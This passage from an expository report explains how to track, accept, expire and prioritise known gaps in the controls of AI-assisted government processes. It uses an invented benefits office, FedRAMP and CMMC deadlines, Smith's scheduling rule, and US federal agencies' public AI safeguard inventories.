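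Some rules can become automated tests that fail whenever the control is absent. Programmers often write such tests before the feature itself. The office could run a script every night that tries to send an unopened draft from a dummy account. It would report a failure each morning until the block worked, and again if a later update broke it. A published example is Microsoft's *Policy waiver exemptions must expire*, a rule for its Azure cloud service. It checks each waiver from a company's own policies and passes only those with an expiry date within a set maximum. A test like this is easy to repeat, but it tries only the routes its author thought of. A script that presses the send button would not detect that caseworkers can paste a draft into an ordinary email.

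AI can also draft the list. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) describes GapToCompliance, a tool built at the travel technology company Amadeus. It takes an organisation's answers to a questionnaire about the EU AI Act and sorts what is missing into 20 types of gap. Fixed rules search the answers for phrases such as "no automated monitoring", and a language model handles ambiguous answers. The model then removes a gap if another answer clearly shows that the organisation has the capability.

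The evaluation used 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The tool had a precision of 0.800 (the share of reported gaps that were right) and a recall of 0.865 (the share of real gaps that it found). That works out at 40 reported gaps, of which 32 were right and eight wrong, with five real gaps missed. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × 0.800 × 0.865 / (0.800 + 0.865) = 0.831.

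The best alternative, the older model GPT-4o given a few worked examples, scored 0.533, or about 24 correct gaps out of 53 reported. The tool made no mistakes about log retention, which only requires comparing the stated period with the Act's six-month minimum, but the paper lists such a gap for only one of the nine systems.

The numbers are small, and nobody formally measured how well the two experts agreed. In preliminary tests, the last pass cut false reports from 69% to 12%, but at aggressive settings it also removed real gaps, lowering recall from 1.000 to 0.710. An office that checks each item by hand would do better to keep the false reports, because it can delete them but will never see a gap the tool has dropped.

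A more basic problem is that the tool relies on written answers and does not test the running system. If the office wrote that caseworkers read every draft, and nothing else in its answers cast doubt on that, the tool would have no basis for reporting G-1. It is good at sorting weaknesses that an organisation has already partly admitted, but someone still has to try the system to find the others.

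### The office's register

After reading and testing its rules, the benefits office might have six entries. The table leaves out the date each gap was first seen, its scope and the evidence for it, which the full records would contain.

| Entry | Stated control | Actual state | Compensating control | Owner and planned closure | Closure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | Caseworkers read every draft before sending it | The send button works on unopened drafts | A supervisor compares drafts and letters every Monday | Head of software: block unopened drafts by 31 March | Try to send an unopened draft from each kind of device |
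| G-2 | A filter removes personal data from everything the model receives | The filter skips attachments | Caseworkers check attachments by hand | Data protection officer: extend the filter by 30 April | Upload invented personal data in every accepted file format and inspect what the model receives |
| G-3 | The office keeps AI logs for six months | The system deletes them after 30 days | An engineer copies the logs elsewhere every week | Head of software: change the setting by 31 January | Retrieve a log that is six months old |
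| G-4 | The office tests every model update before using it | The vendor's updates go live at once | A supervisor checks 50 letters after each announced update | Head of purchasing: get control of updates from the vendor by 30 June | Try to switch to an untested version |
| G-5 | A different caseworker handles each appeal | The queue gives appeals to whoever is free | The appeals manager checks the names every day | Head of appeals: exclude the first caseworker by 31 May | File a test appeal when only the first caseworker is free |
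| G-6 | AI spending stops at the council's monthly limit | The vendor bills without a limit | A finance officer checks the running total every week | Head of finance: set a hard limit by 28 February | Set a limit of $1 on a test account and see whether requests stop |

The office numbered the gaps in the order it listed them, not by importance. G-6 is on the list only because the council set a spending limit when it approved the system.

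Some of the tests take longer than the repairs. An engineer can correct the retention setting for G-3 in a minute, but the oldest surviving log on that day is 30 days old, so the office must wait another five months before it can retrieve a six-month-old log. The new setting is useful evidence in the meantime, but it does not rule out a forgotten clean-up job that deletes the same files.

Several compensating controls in the table are weak. For G-2, the office relies on busy caseworkers to spot personal data in attachments, although it bought the filter to do this. The check for G-4 happens only if the vendor announces the update.

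### Taking G-1 to closure

On 20 March the software team releases the block and marks G-1 as done. CMS calls this status "pending verification", which means that the planned steps are complete but somebody still has to confirm that they worked. Under CMS rules, a system's own security officer can close low and moderate weaknesses, but a cyber risk adviser has to close high and critical ones. If penetration testers found the weakness, they must repeat the test and close the entry themselves.

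The office follows that last rule. On 24 March the tester who found the gap tries again. The office computers block the unopened draft, but the tablets, which run an older version of the software, send it, so G-1 stays open. The entry now covers only the tablets and lists a new estimate of 30 April next to the original date of 31 March.

The team updates the tablets. On 28 April the tester repeats the attempt on both kinds of device with every type of letter, and also tries a bulk-sending menu that a caseworker has mentioned. The block stops every attempt. The tester files the software versions and the log of refused attempts, and closes G-1. The nightly script keeps running, and if a later update breaks the block, the office will reopen G-1 under the same number so readers can see that it has failed before.

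The block does not make caseworkers read what they open, so the office lists that remainder as a new entry, G-7.

### Closed, accepted, expired and withdrawn

Software cannot easily make someone read, so G-7 may never close the way G-1 did. Its entry could end up in any of three other states.

| State | What has happened | Does the control work? | Is it still a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | A test has succeeded across the whole scope | Yes | No |
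| Accepted | A named official tolerates the gap until a set date | No | Yes |
| Expired | The date has passed with no fix and no new decision | No | Yes, and it needs a decision |
| Withdrawn | The organisation has openly dropped the promise | No | No, but the entry stays visible |

Suppose the head of benefits accepts G-7 until 30 September, on condition that a supervisor rechecks 20 letters a week. Accepting the gap does not change the control. FedRAMP has applied this principle to exceptions in its security plans. Approved exceptions still count as open risks, stay on the "Open" tab and need periodic reassessment. The IRS, by contrast, puts accepted entries through the same closure review as completed ones, which makes it easier to count the two together.

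Scores can blur the difference further. Microsoft's *Exempt resources from recommendations*, an older help page for its cloud security tool, describes how the tool scored a problem that a customer had marked as solved by another company's product. The tool awarded no points for the solution but stopped deducting points for the problem, so the customer's security score went up, even though the tool had not checked whether the other product worked. A register avoids this if it publishes separate totals for closed and accepted entries. A substitute control can close a gap only after it passes the same kind of test as the original.

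If nobody has acted by 1 October, the acceptance of G-7 expires. Azure keeps an expired exemption on file but no longer honours it, so the resource is again subject to the policy, according to Microsoft's *Exemption structure*. For the office, G-7 likewise returns to the list of gaps awaiting a decision, with the lapsed acceptance in its history.

A deadline can also push entries the other way. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), which becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026 with a grace period until March, a cloud provider must label a weakness "accepted" if it has not fully dealt with it within 192 days of evaluating it. This stops a provider from describing the same weakness as in progress for years, but it also reduces what the provider must report. For other weaknesses, the provider must estimate when it will next reduce the potential impact, and explain any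 that are overdue. For accepted ones, it must explain why they are accepted, but the required details include neither a target date nor an expiry date. A gap register that copied the 192-day limit should still require both dates for accepted entries.

The office may instead decide that it cannot promise that caseworkers read every word. It could change the manual to say that they open each draft and check the deadline against the case file, and then withdraw G-7. VA OIG's public tracker has a comparable label for audit recommendations, "Closed-Not Implemented", which makes clear that the recommendation was not carried out. The withdrawn entry should show the old promise, the new one, the date and the official who made the change, because applicants may have relied on the old wording. If a law or the council requires caseworkers to read every word, the office cannot withdraw the entry on its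 own authority. It can ask for the requirement to be changed, but the gap stays on the list until that happens.

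## Which gaps may stay open, and which are closed first?

The benefits office now has seven gaps, and most of the repairs need the same engineer, so some controls will be missing for months. The office has to decide whether it may keep using the AI system without each missing control, and which gap the engineer should close first. Security and aviation rules offer models for the first decision, and the second is an old problem in factory scheduling.

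### Plans with dates but no limits

The plan of action and milestones began in June 2001, when OMB told federal agencies in a memo to submit a plan by 31 October for correcting the security weaknesses found in their annual reviews. In a second memo in mid-October, OMB sent them a spreadsheet format with columns for the weakness, the office responsible, the resources needed, the completion date, the milestones and any changes to them, the review or audit that found the weakness, and the status. As at CMS, the first completion date stays fixed, and agencies may enter "completed" only after testing the fix.

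G-1 has no resources column and would be better with one, because a manager can't choose sensibly between two gaps without knowing what each would take to close. The column covers money as well as obstacles such as a staff shortage or an old system the agency has to replace first.

One of OMB's sample rows concerns a system that nobody had tested regularly for weaknesses. The agency would arrange a test by 15 October, list the extra controls needed by 15 November, and install and test them by 15 January. But OMB set no maximum time for closing a gap, so an agency could choose a much later date and run the system in the meantime.

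The plan has since become a control itself. In SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls for federal systems, CA-5 requires a plan for each system and PM-4 requires an organisation-wide process for maintaining the plans. PM-4, whose text the software vendor Cloudaware reproduces in *PM-4 Plan of Action and Milestones Process*, also requires organisations to review their plans against priorities they set themselves.

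### FedRAMP's time limits

FedRAMP sets time limits for fixing security findings in cloud services. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud security company Knox Systems, say that under its older process a provider scanned its service monthly and copied the findings into a plan of action. The provider had 30 days from the scan to fix a high-severity finding and 90 days to fix a moderate one.

Under the replacement, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a provider rates each weakness by its potential impact on the agencies that use the service, then considers whether an attacker could probably exploit it and reach it from the internet. Certifications have four classes, A to D, and D has the shortest time limits. These are the limits for class C, counted from the day the provider evaluates the weakness.

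| Potential impact | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

FedRAMP's time limits are recommendations, and a provider can meet one by lowering a weakness's impact without removing the weakness. If the provider lowers a weakness from level 5 to level 4 in time, the longer limit for level 4 then applies. Weaknesses below level 2 have no limit, and the provider deals with them during routine work as it sees fit.

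FedRAMP counts more than software flaws as vulnerabilities. If a provider's record describes a control in a way that is no longer true, the provider has to find and fix that statement like any other vulnerability. Such a statement is close to the definition of a gap. By this standard, the office would have to correct the sentence in its manual about reading every draft, even if no applicant had yet received a wrong letter.

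Responsibility for the plan of action is moving to the customer. Ignyte, a compliance software vendor, says the 2026 rules make agencies responsible for these plans. In a preview from May, FedRAMP advised agencies to use providers' reports to maintain their own plans, for example when they keep using a service with an accepted weakness. The organisation that accepted the risk then keeps the record of it, but an agency has little control over the completion date if the repair is in someone else's software.

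FedRAMP is treating the change of rules much like a gap with a deadline. It had planned to make the new rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Then CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities faster and let them defer lower-risk ones. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) brought the mandatory date forward to 7 December 2026. During the grace period, which now ends in March 2027, late providers can keep their certification under a corrective action plan, and their agency customers will receive notice of it. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

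### What a Pentagon contractor may not defer

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) limits which controls may be missing. It applies to contractors that hold government information. Those with sensitive but unclassified information generally need at least level 2, which has 110 security requirements.

Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met. It loses five points if the missing control could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. The total can fall below zero.

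With some requirements unmet, a contractor can still get a conditional status if it meets the tests that eCFR sets out in a neighbouring section. If *L* is the number of points lost, the score must satisfy

(110 − *L*) / 110 ≥ 0.8,

so the contractor can lose at most 22 points and needs a score of at least 88. It may defer only one-point requirements, with an exception for encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation, which costs three points. Six requirements may not be deferred at all. They include escorting visitors, keeping logs of physical access and having a system security plan.

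Under these tests, a contractor that lacks 22 deferrable one-point controls can get the conditional status with a score of 88, while one that lacks a single five-point control can't get it with a score of 105. This makes sense if the five-point control is the one an attacker would need to get past.

The contractor has 180 days from the date of its conditional status to close everything it deferred, and a new assessment of those items must confirm that it did. Otherwise the status expires. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) lets the Pentagon award contracts during that period, so a contractor can start work with some of its controls missing. At level 1, a contractor may not defer any of the 15 basic requirements.

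Under the eCFR, a requirement the contractor has not implemented is "NOT MET" and earns no points, even if a plan of action covers it. Temporary deficiencies, however, count as met if the contractor reviews them and shows progress towards a fix. A known-gap register should list those too, because the control is not fully working in the meantime.

The programme is only partly in force. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) suspended the phase due to begin on 10 November and limited the programme to self-assessments. The rules on deferral and the 180 days still apply, but contractors now check their own repairs. By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Critics objected mainly to the burden on smaller companies. In October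 a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Limits based on a score fail if the score is wrong. The compliance firm RSI Security, citing a Justice Department statement from June, says the contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110, but a government audit scored it at minus 170. The company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly failed to meet the security requirements of two Navy contracts.

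The benefits office should not copy the 80% threshold. CMMC's requirements come from a fixed NIST list, so a contractor cannot raise its score by adding easy ones. The office writes many of its own rules, so it could reach 80% by adding ten trivial controls and enforcing all of them. A list of controls that the office is never allowed to defer would be much harder to weaken.

### Flying with a fault

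Aviation has long used minimum equipment lists to set out in advance which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline prepares its own version, which may be stricter but not looser. Each entry gives the number of units installed, the number that must work, and any conditions for flying without the rest, such as a limit on the route or an extra check by mechanics.

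The list also sets a repair interval. Category B items must be repaired within three days, category C within ten and category D within 120, not counting the day the fault is recorded. Each category A entry gives its own interval. If the interval passes without a repair or an authorised extension, the aircraft stays on the ground.

In aviation, any item that affects safety and is not on the list must work. CMMC instead lets a contractor defer any one-point requirement that the rules do not exclude. The aviation approach is safer for an organisation that hasn't thought through all its controls, because an item it forgets to list cannot be deferred.

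The regulator and the airline also decide which faults are tolerable before anything breaks, so a mechanic with a full flight waiting does not have to judge whether a fault is serious. A manager at the benefits office who discovers a missing control on the day the queue doubles is under similar pressure, and will probably find reasons to carry on if the decision is left to them.

The office could therefore agree with the council, control by control, how long each one may go unenforced. It might bar caseworkers from giving the model any attachment that the personal data filter cannot read. It might also allow the send button to stay unfixed for at most 90 days, provided that the supervisor does the Monday comparison every week. If the supervisor missed a Monday, AI drafting would stop until the comparison was done. A spending limit could go unenforced for longer without hurting any applicant.

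The analogy is imperfect because an aircraft type has a known set of parts, and manufacturers and regulators have decades of experience with how they fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI drafting in a benefits office, so the 90 days is a judgement, and the office should revise it when it learns more.

### The order of work

The engineer needs only two quantities to decide the order in which to close the gaps that may stay open for a while. The weekly harm, *h*, is the harm that closing a gap would prevent each week. The work, *p*, is the number of weeks the engineer would spend closing it.

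The weekly harm from a gap includes only the part of the risk that closing it would prevent. In the earlier example, wrong appeal deadlines cost applicants $14,000 a year, but blocking unopened drafts would prevent only about $3,600 of that, or $69 a week. Suppose the office adds the other harms from unread drafts and gets a total of $600 a week. All the figures here are invented.

| Gap | Weekly harm, *h* | Weeks of work, *p* | *h* / *p* |
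|---|---|---|---|
| Unread drafts (G-1) | $600 | 6 | 100 |
| Unfiltered attachments (G-2) | $400 | 2 | 200 |
| Deleted logs (G-3) | $90 | 1 | 90 |

The engineer spends most of the week for the logs looking for forgotten clean-up jobs. *p* excludes the months of waiting for the closure test, because the engineer can do other work in that time.

A gap that does *h* harm per week until the engineer closes it in week *C* does *h* × *C* harm in all, and the office wants the order with the lowest total across all gaps. Wayne Smith solved this problem for factory jobs in 1956, in *Various Optimizers for Single-Stage Production*. If one team finishes each job before starting the next, it should start with the job that has the highest ratio of *h* to *p*, the time the job takes, and work down to the lowest.

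The proof needs only two neighbouring jobs, *i* and *j*. Doing *i* first makes *j* wait *p*ᵢ weeks longer, which adds *h*ⱼ*p*ᵢ to the total. Doing *j* first makes *i* wait *p*ⱼ weeks longer, which adds *h*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. So *i* should go first when *h*ⱼ*p*ᵢ is less than *h*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, or equivalently when *h*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ is greater than *h*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ. Swapping the two leaves every other job's finishing time unchanged. Any order that breaks the rule contains at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total.

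For the office, the rule puts attachments first, then drafts, then logs. The engineer finishes them after two, eight and nine weeks, so the total is

400 × 2 + 600 × 8 + 90 × 9 = 6,410.

Two other approaches seem natural but cost more.

| Approach | Order | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio first | Attachments, drafts, logs | $6,410 |
| Easiest first | Logs, attachments, drafts | $6,690 |
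| Worst first | Drafts, attachments, logs | $7,610 |

Starting with the worst gap costs $1,200 more than the best order, because attachments go unfiltered for six extra weeks while the engineer rebuilds the send button. Starting with the easiest gap does better here, but it would do badly if the quick fixes prevented almost no harm.

Before doing this calculation, the office had set target dates of January for logs, March for drafts and April for attachments. If one engineer did all the work in that order without a break, the total would be $7,890, the highest of the six possible orders. Each owner probably chose a date that looked reasonable for their own gap without considering who else needed the engineer.

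### When the harm changes, so does the order

The $600 for unread drafts takes no account of the supervisor's Monday comparison. Suppose that it halves the harm, because about half of the applicants who received a wrong letter get a corrected one in time. The weekly harm falls to $300 and the ratio to 50, below the 90 for logs. The best order is now attachments, logs, drafts:

400 × 2 + 90 × 3 + 300 × 9 = 3,770.

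Keeping the old order would cost $4,010. The compensating control saves far more than the change of order, since the lowest possible total without it was $6,410. A manager with a spare hour should check that the Monday comparison works before refining the ranking.

But a decent compensating control can keep a gap open indefinitely. The office will find new gaps, and each one with a ratio above 50 will go ahead of the send button. Smith's rule allows this because it assumes a fixed list of jobs. A maximum age, like CMMC's 180 days or the airlines' repair intervals, prevents it. When a gap reaches that age, the office has to close it, stop the affected work or ask a named official to accept it publicly.

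Stopping part of the process changes the ranking too. The office could tell caseworkers to write by hand every letter that involves an attachment. Suppose this removes the $400 of harm but costs $150 a week in staff time. The ratio for attachments drops from 200 to 75, and the best order becomes drafts, logs, attachments, with a total of $5,580. That is $830 less than the total for the best order with the process running, and it protects applicants' data from the first day. Before ranking a gap, a manager should ask what it would cost to stop using the AI system for the cases it affects.

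Some gaps should stop the process whatever their ratio. If the law forbids the office to send health records to the vendor, the office cannot weigh breaking the law against six weeks of engineering. The same holds for a rare but catastrophic failure, such as an agent erasing every applicant's file. Nobody should rank such a gap below others by multiplying a tiny, unknown probability by an enormous loss.

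A legal deadline also restricts the order. If the office had to fix its logs first, the best order would be logs, attachments, drafts. The three gaps would then cause $6,690 of harm, $280 more than without the deadline, which may be acceptable to comply with the law.

Gaps can also make each other worse, so estimating the harm from each one separately can mislead. If an applicant complains in May about a letter sent in February, the office needs the February log to find out whether anyone opened the draft. With G-1 and G-3 both open, it cannot tell, and it may repeat the mistake with other applicants. Closing either gap changes the harm from the other. Airline crews likewise have to consider how several faults could combine, even when the list allows each one separately.

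The rule also assumes that harm continues at a steady rate and that one person does the work. If the office doubles its use of AI drafting in the spring, the figure for unread drafts will probably double too. With two engineers, taking the highest ratio first is still a sensible start, but it doesn't always give the lowest total harm.

### Decision trees and fixed dates

Security teams must rank far more weaknesses than a benefits office does, and many have become dissatisfied with numerical scores. In 2019 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a decision tree instead, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, using words instead of numbers, and each combination of answers leads to an action.

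CISA's version has four questions. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so? Could an attacker automate the attack? Would it give partial or total control of the system? How much would it harm the organisation's mission and the public's well-being? Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four outcomes, from "track" (fixing the flaw at the normal time) to "act" (fixing it as soon as possible). The answers aren't combined into a numerical score, so two people who disagree can see which answer they disagree about.

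The benefits office could use a small decision tree that sorts gaps by whether the harm is reversible and, if not, whether a compensating control has passed a test. Attachments go in the top group, because the office cannot reliably recall personal data from the vendor and nobody has tested the caseworkers' manual checks. Drafts and logs also involve harm that may be permanent, but both go in the middle group if the Monday comparison and the weekly copying of logs have each passed a test. The tree does not rank those two gaps or account for one needing six weeks and the other one week, so the office can use the tree to form the groups and the ratio to order the gaps within each group.

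Fixed due dates require even less judgement from the people doing the repairs. In 2021 CISA began a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, with a deadline for federal agencies to fix each one. For newly discovered flaws, the deadline was usually two weeks after listing. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

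Anyone can check whether an agency met such a date, and an entry is based on an actual attack instead of an estimate. But a deadline does not give the office more engineering time. If all three of its gaps had to close within two weeks, the engineer could finish either the attachments or the logs, and someone would still have to choose between them. The drafts would be late in either case.

CISA has now moved closer to a decision tree. Its June 2026 directive revokes the 2021 one and gives agencies as little as three days to patch some flaws (Toulas, 2026, *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*). HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria that determine the urgency: the system's exposure, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and its technical impact. Three of them closely resemble questions in the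 SSVC tree. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA gave AI as part of the reason for the directive, since AI increases the number of known vulnerabilities and shortens the time before attackers use them.

No public catalogue lists which missing controls in AI-assisted processes have already led to harm, so the office cannot copy those dates. It could apply the same principle to its own history by giving any gap that has contributed to an incident a short, fixed deadline that no ranking can extend.

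### Is a rough number worse than judgement?

A critic could fairly say that the $600 is a guess, that dividing it by another guess makes the result less reliable, and that a total of $6,410 makes the office appear to know more than it does. Cox's work on risk matrices supports this criticism by showing that a tidy scheme can rank risks worse than chance. An experienced caseworker might know without any calculation that unread letters do the most damage.

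The caseworker may well be right about the damage, but ranking by damage alone gives the worst-first order, which ignores repair time. Smith's rule also tolerates some error. If the estimates of harm and work are right on average and independent of each other, ranking by the averages still gives the lowest expected total. The ratings Cox criticised don't tolerate error in this way, because "high" and "medium" are not amounts that can be averaged or divided.

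It is also easy to check which guesses affect the best order. With the other figures fixed, the order depends on the weekly harm from unread drafts as follows.

| Weekly harm from unread drafts | Best order |
|---|---|
| Below $540 | Attachments, logs, drafts |
| $540 to $1,200 | Attachments, drafts, logs |
| Above $1,200 | Drafts, attachments, logs |

Attachments stay first unless the true figure for drafts is more than double the estimate. The order of drafts and logs is much less certain, but at $600 a week, putting them in the wrong order adds only $60 to the total. The engineer's estimate for the attachments deserves more attention, because drafts should go first if that job takes more than four weeks instead of two.

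The objection is stronger where people disagree about what counts as harm. If the office counted only missed appeals, the figure for drafts would be $69 a week and drafts would come last. An applicant who loses $2,000 may also lose their home, while the same loss would hardly affect the council. Someone has to judge how much weight that difference deserves, because it can't be calculated, and readers who see only a dollar figure may not realize that anyone made that judgment.

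People can also manipulate the figures. An owner who wants the engineer sooner can claim that a six-week job will take two, which triples its ratio. The office can discourage this by asking the engineer for the estimates and comparing them later with the time each job took.

The reasons for the order therefore matter more in the register than the totals. For example, the office could write that it will fix attachments first because personal data may leave its control every day and the repair should take about two weeks. A councillor can question either reason without knowing Smith's rule. When the totals for two gaps are as close as those for drafts and logs, the manager can put either first and record why.

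## What happened when US agencies had to publish missing AI safeguards?

The inventory of AI uses that US federal agencies have to publish is probably the closest thing to a public known-gap register for government AI. For riskier systems, agencies must report whether each required safeguard is in place, so they sometimes disclose that one is missing. Agencies had until April 2026 to add the missing safeguards or stop using the systems. Some added them, while others cleared entries by changing the system's label.

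### Two memos and two deadlines

An executive order created the inventories in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later, according to *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop. GAO checked 20 of the early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

In March 2024, Young added safeguards to the process with OMB memo M-24-10. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required agencies to manage the risks of AI that affects people's rights or safety. An agency that had not adopted the required safeguards for such a system by 1 December 2024 had to stop using it or get an extension.

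By mid-December, agencies had reported 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of those had received extensions of up to a year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies most often asked for more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks. Before granting an extension, OMB considered why the agency was late, how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and which critical services might stop if the system went offline.

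An extension therefore had much of what a gap entry needs, including a reason, a compensating control and a deadline. The public inventory marked which uses had an extension, so an outsider could see that a safeguard was missing and that the agency had at most a year to add it.

The year had not ended when the new administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) kept most of the safeguards but gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document them or "safely discontinue" the system. A system that missed the December 2024 deadline could therefore run without a required safeguard for another 16 months.

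The new memo applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, services or safety. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police and fraud detection in public benefits. An official may decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

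M-25-21 allows waivers but not extensions. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for one system after a written risk assessment, if applying the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

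### What the form leaves out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) adds nine fields to the form for high-impact systems in full use. Each agency reports whether it has tested the system before deployment, completed an impact assessment, had an independent review, set up monitoring, trained the operators, built in a fail-safe and given people a way to appeal. It also describes the system's potential impacts and how it consulted users and the public.

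An agency may withhold an entry where the law allows, for example under the exemptions in freedom of information law. But OMB forbids withholding one to hide a violation of the law or to "prevent embarrassment to an organization or agency". If only some details are sensitive, the agency has to publish the rest. If it withholds a whole system, it still has to include that system in a public count of waived safeguards. Any organisation that publishes a gap register could adopt these rules unchanged, since embarrassment is the most likely reason for leaving a gap out.

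The form is much weaker at recording how a gap will close. Most of the nine answers are multiple choice, and the form has no field for the person responsible, a target date or proof that the safeguard works. The only contact is an email address, which the public version can replace with a general one, and the only date is the day the system or pilot started. OMB's security plans, by contrast, have had columns for the responsible office and the completion date since 2001.

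In practice, 3 April 2026 worked as the target date for every missing safeguard until it passed. An entry that still read "in progress" on 4 April had no target date, and the form has no place to enter a new one.

### How many safeguards were missing?

OMB combined the agencies' lists for 2025 into one file, last updated on 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports a total of 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses.

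*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an AI Analytics website that rebuilds the inventory from OMB's file, counts the answers for each safeguard across all 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
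| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Only systems in full use had to answer, but the 445 uses include pilots and systems still in development. The share of blank answers that AI Analytics stresses, about seven in ten, therefore makes the agencies look worse than they were. The completed answers are more informative. For each safeguard, agencies gave answers for about 127 uses. They reported finished testing for roughly a third of those, and an appeal process for only 16, which is 17% of the uses where they considered one applicable.

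Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) provides a better measure of compliance because it examines deployed systems separately. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But this figure counts incomplete entries, and a blank field might belong to a system with a good fail-safe that nobody recorded. The count in the table has no category for "no", so readers cannot distinguish the safeguards that agencies lack from those they failed to report.

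OMB's combined file also seems to lack some late changes. Veterans Affairs said in April that it had met the requirements, which would mean finished testing for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The file lists finished testing for only 45 uses across the whole government. Either it predates the department's update or the two contradict each other.

Brookings and AI Analytics count 41 agencies, while Government Executive counts 56. Under OMB's guidance, an agency could list individual uses, report common commercial tools on a separate form, or declare that it used no AI. The 15 agencies missing from the lower count probably submitted only the form or a declaration, so they have no individual uses in the file.

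Reports of how fast government AI use is growing differ because they use different counts for 2024. Government Executive reports a 105% increase from an early count of 1,757 uses. Brookings reports a 69% increase, which is consistent with the final count of 2,133 reported by FedScoop.

### The deadline, agency by agency

Reporters contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and compared their replies with their inventories. The table summarises the findings for twelve of those agencies, from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

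| Agency | Reply | Public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | All nine fields filled in for 90 deployed uses, and four others retired or moved back to development |
| Labor | It had paused or ended anything that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal data |
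| State | It had not decommissioned any use | One high-impact use retired, and no information on appeals for the other two |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use | No risk levels |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still checking its uses | A records system relabelled as not high-impact, and safeguards missing for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | None | Two deployed uses relabelled as not high-impact |
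| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | None | No update |

NASA's case is the best argument for publishing. A spokesperson gave a reassuring answer, but anyone could see from the agency's list that two safeguards were unfinished. The General Services Administration's answer may be as accurate as any other in the table, but outsiders could not check it because the agency's list did not identify the high-impact uses.

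The four uses that Veterans Affairs took out of deployment may be a success, since the memo calls for stopping a system if safeguards are missing at the deadline. But the inventory records only a change of status, which could mean that staff stopped using the tool or that somebody edited a field. A gap register would need evidence that the tool was off.

Homeland Security's January inventory had already listed serious gaps. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025, but by January the agency had not finished the impact assessment or monitoring plan and had not set up a fail-safe or a way to appeal.

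Under M-25-21, ICE had to add those safeguards by 3 April or stop using the app. The department did not update its public inventory until July, so for more than three months the public could not tell from it whether ICE had done either. The department was in a partial shutdown at the deadline, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse because people had known the date was coming.

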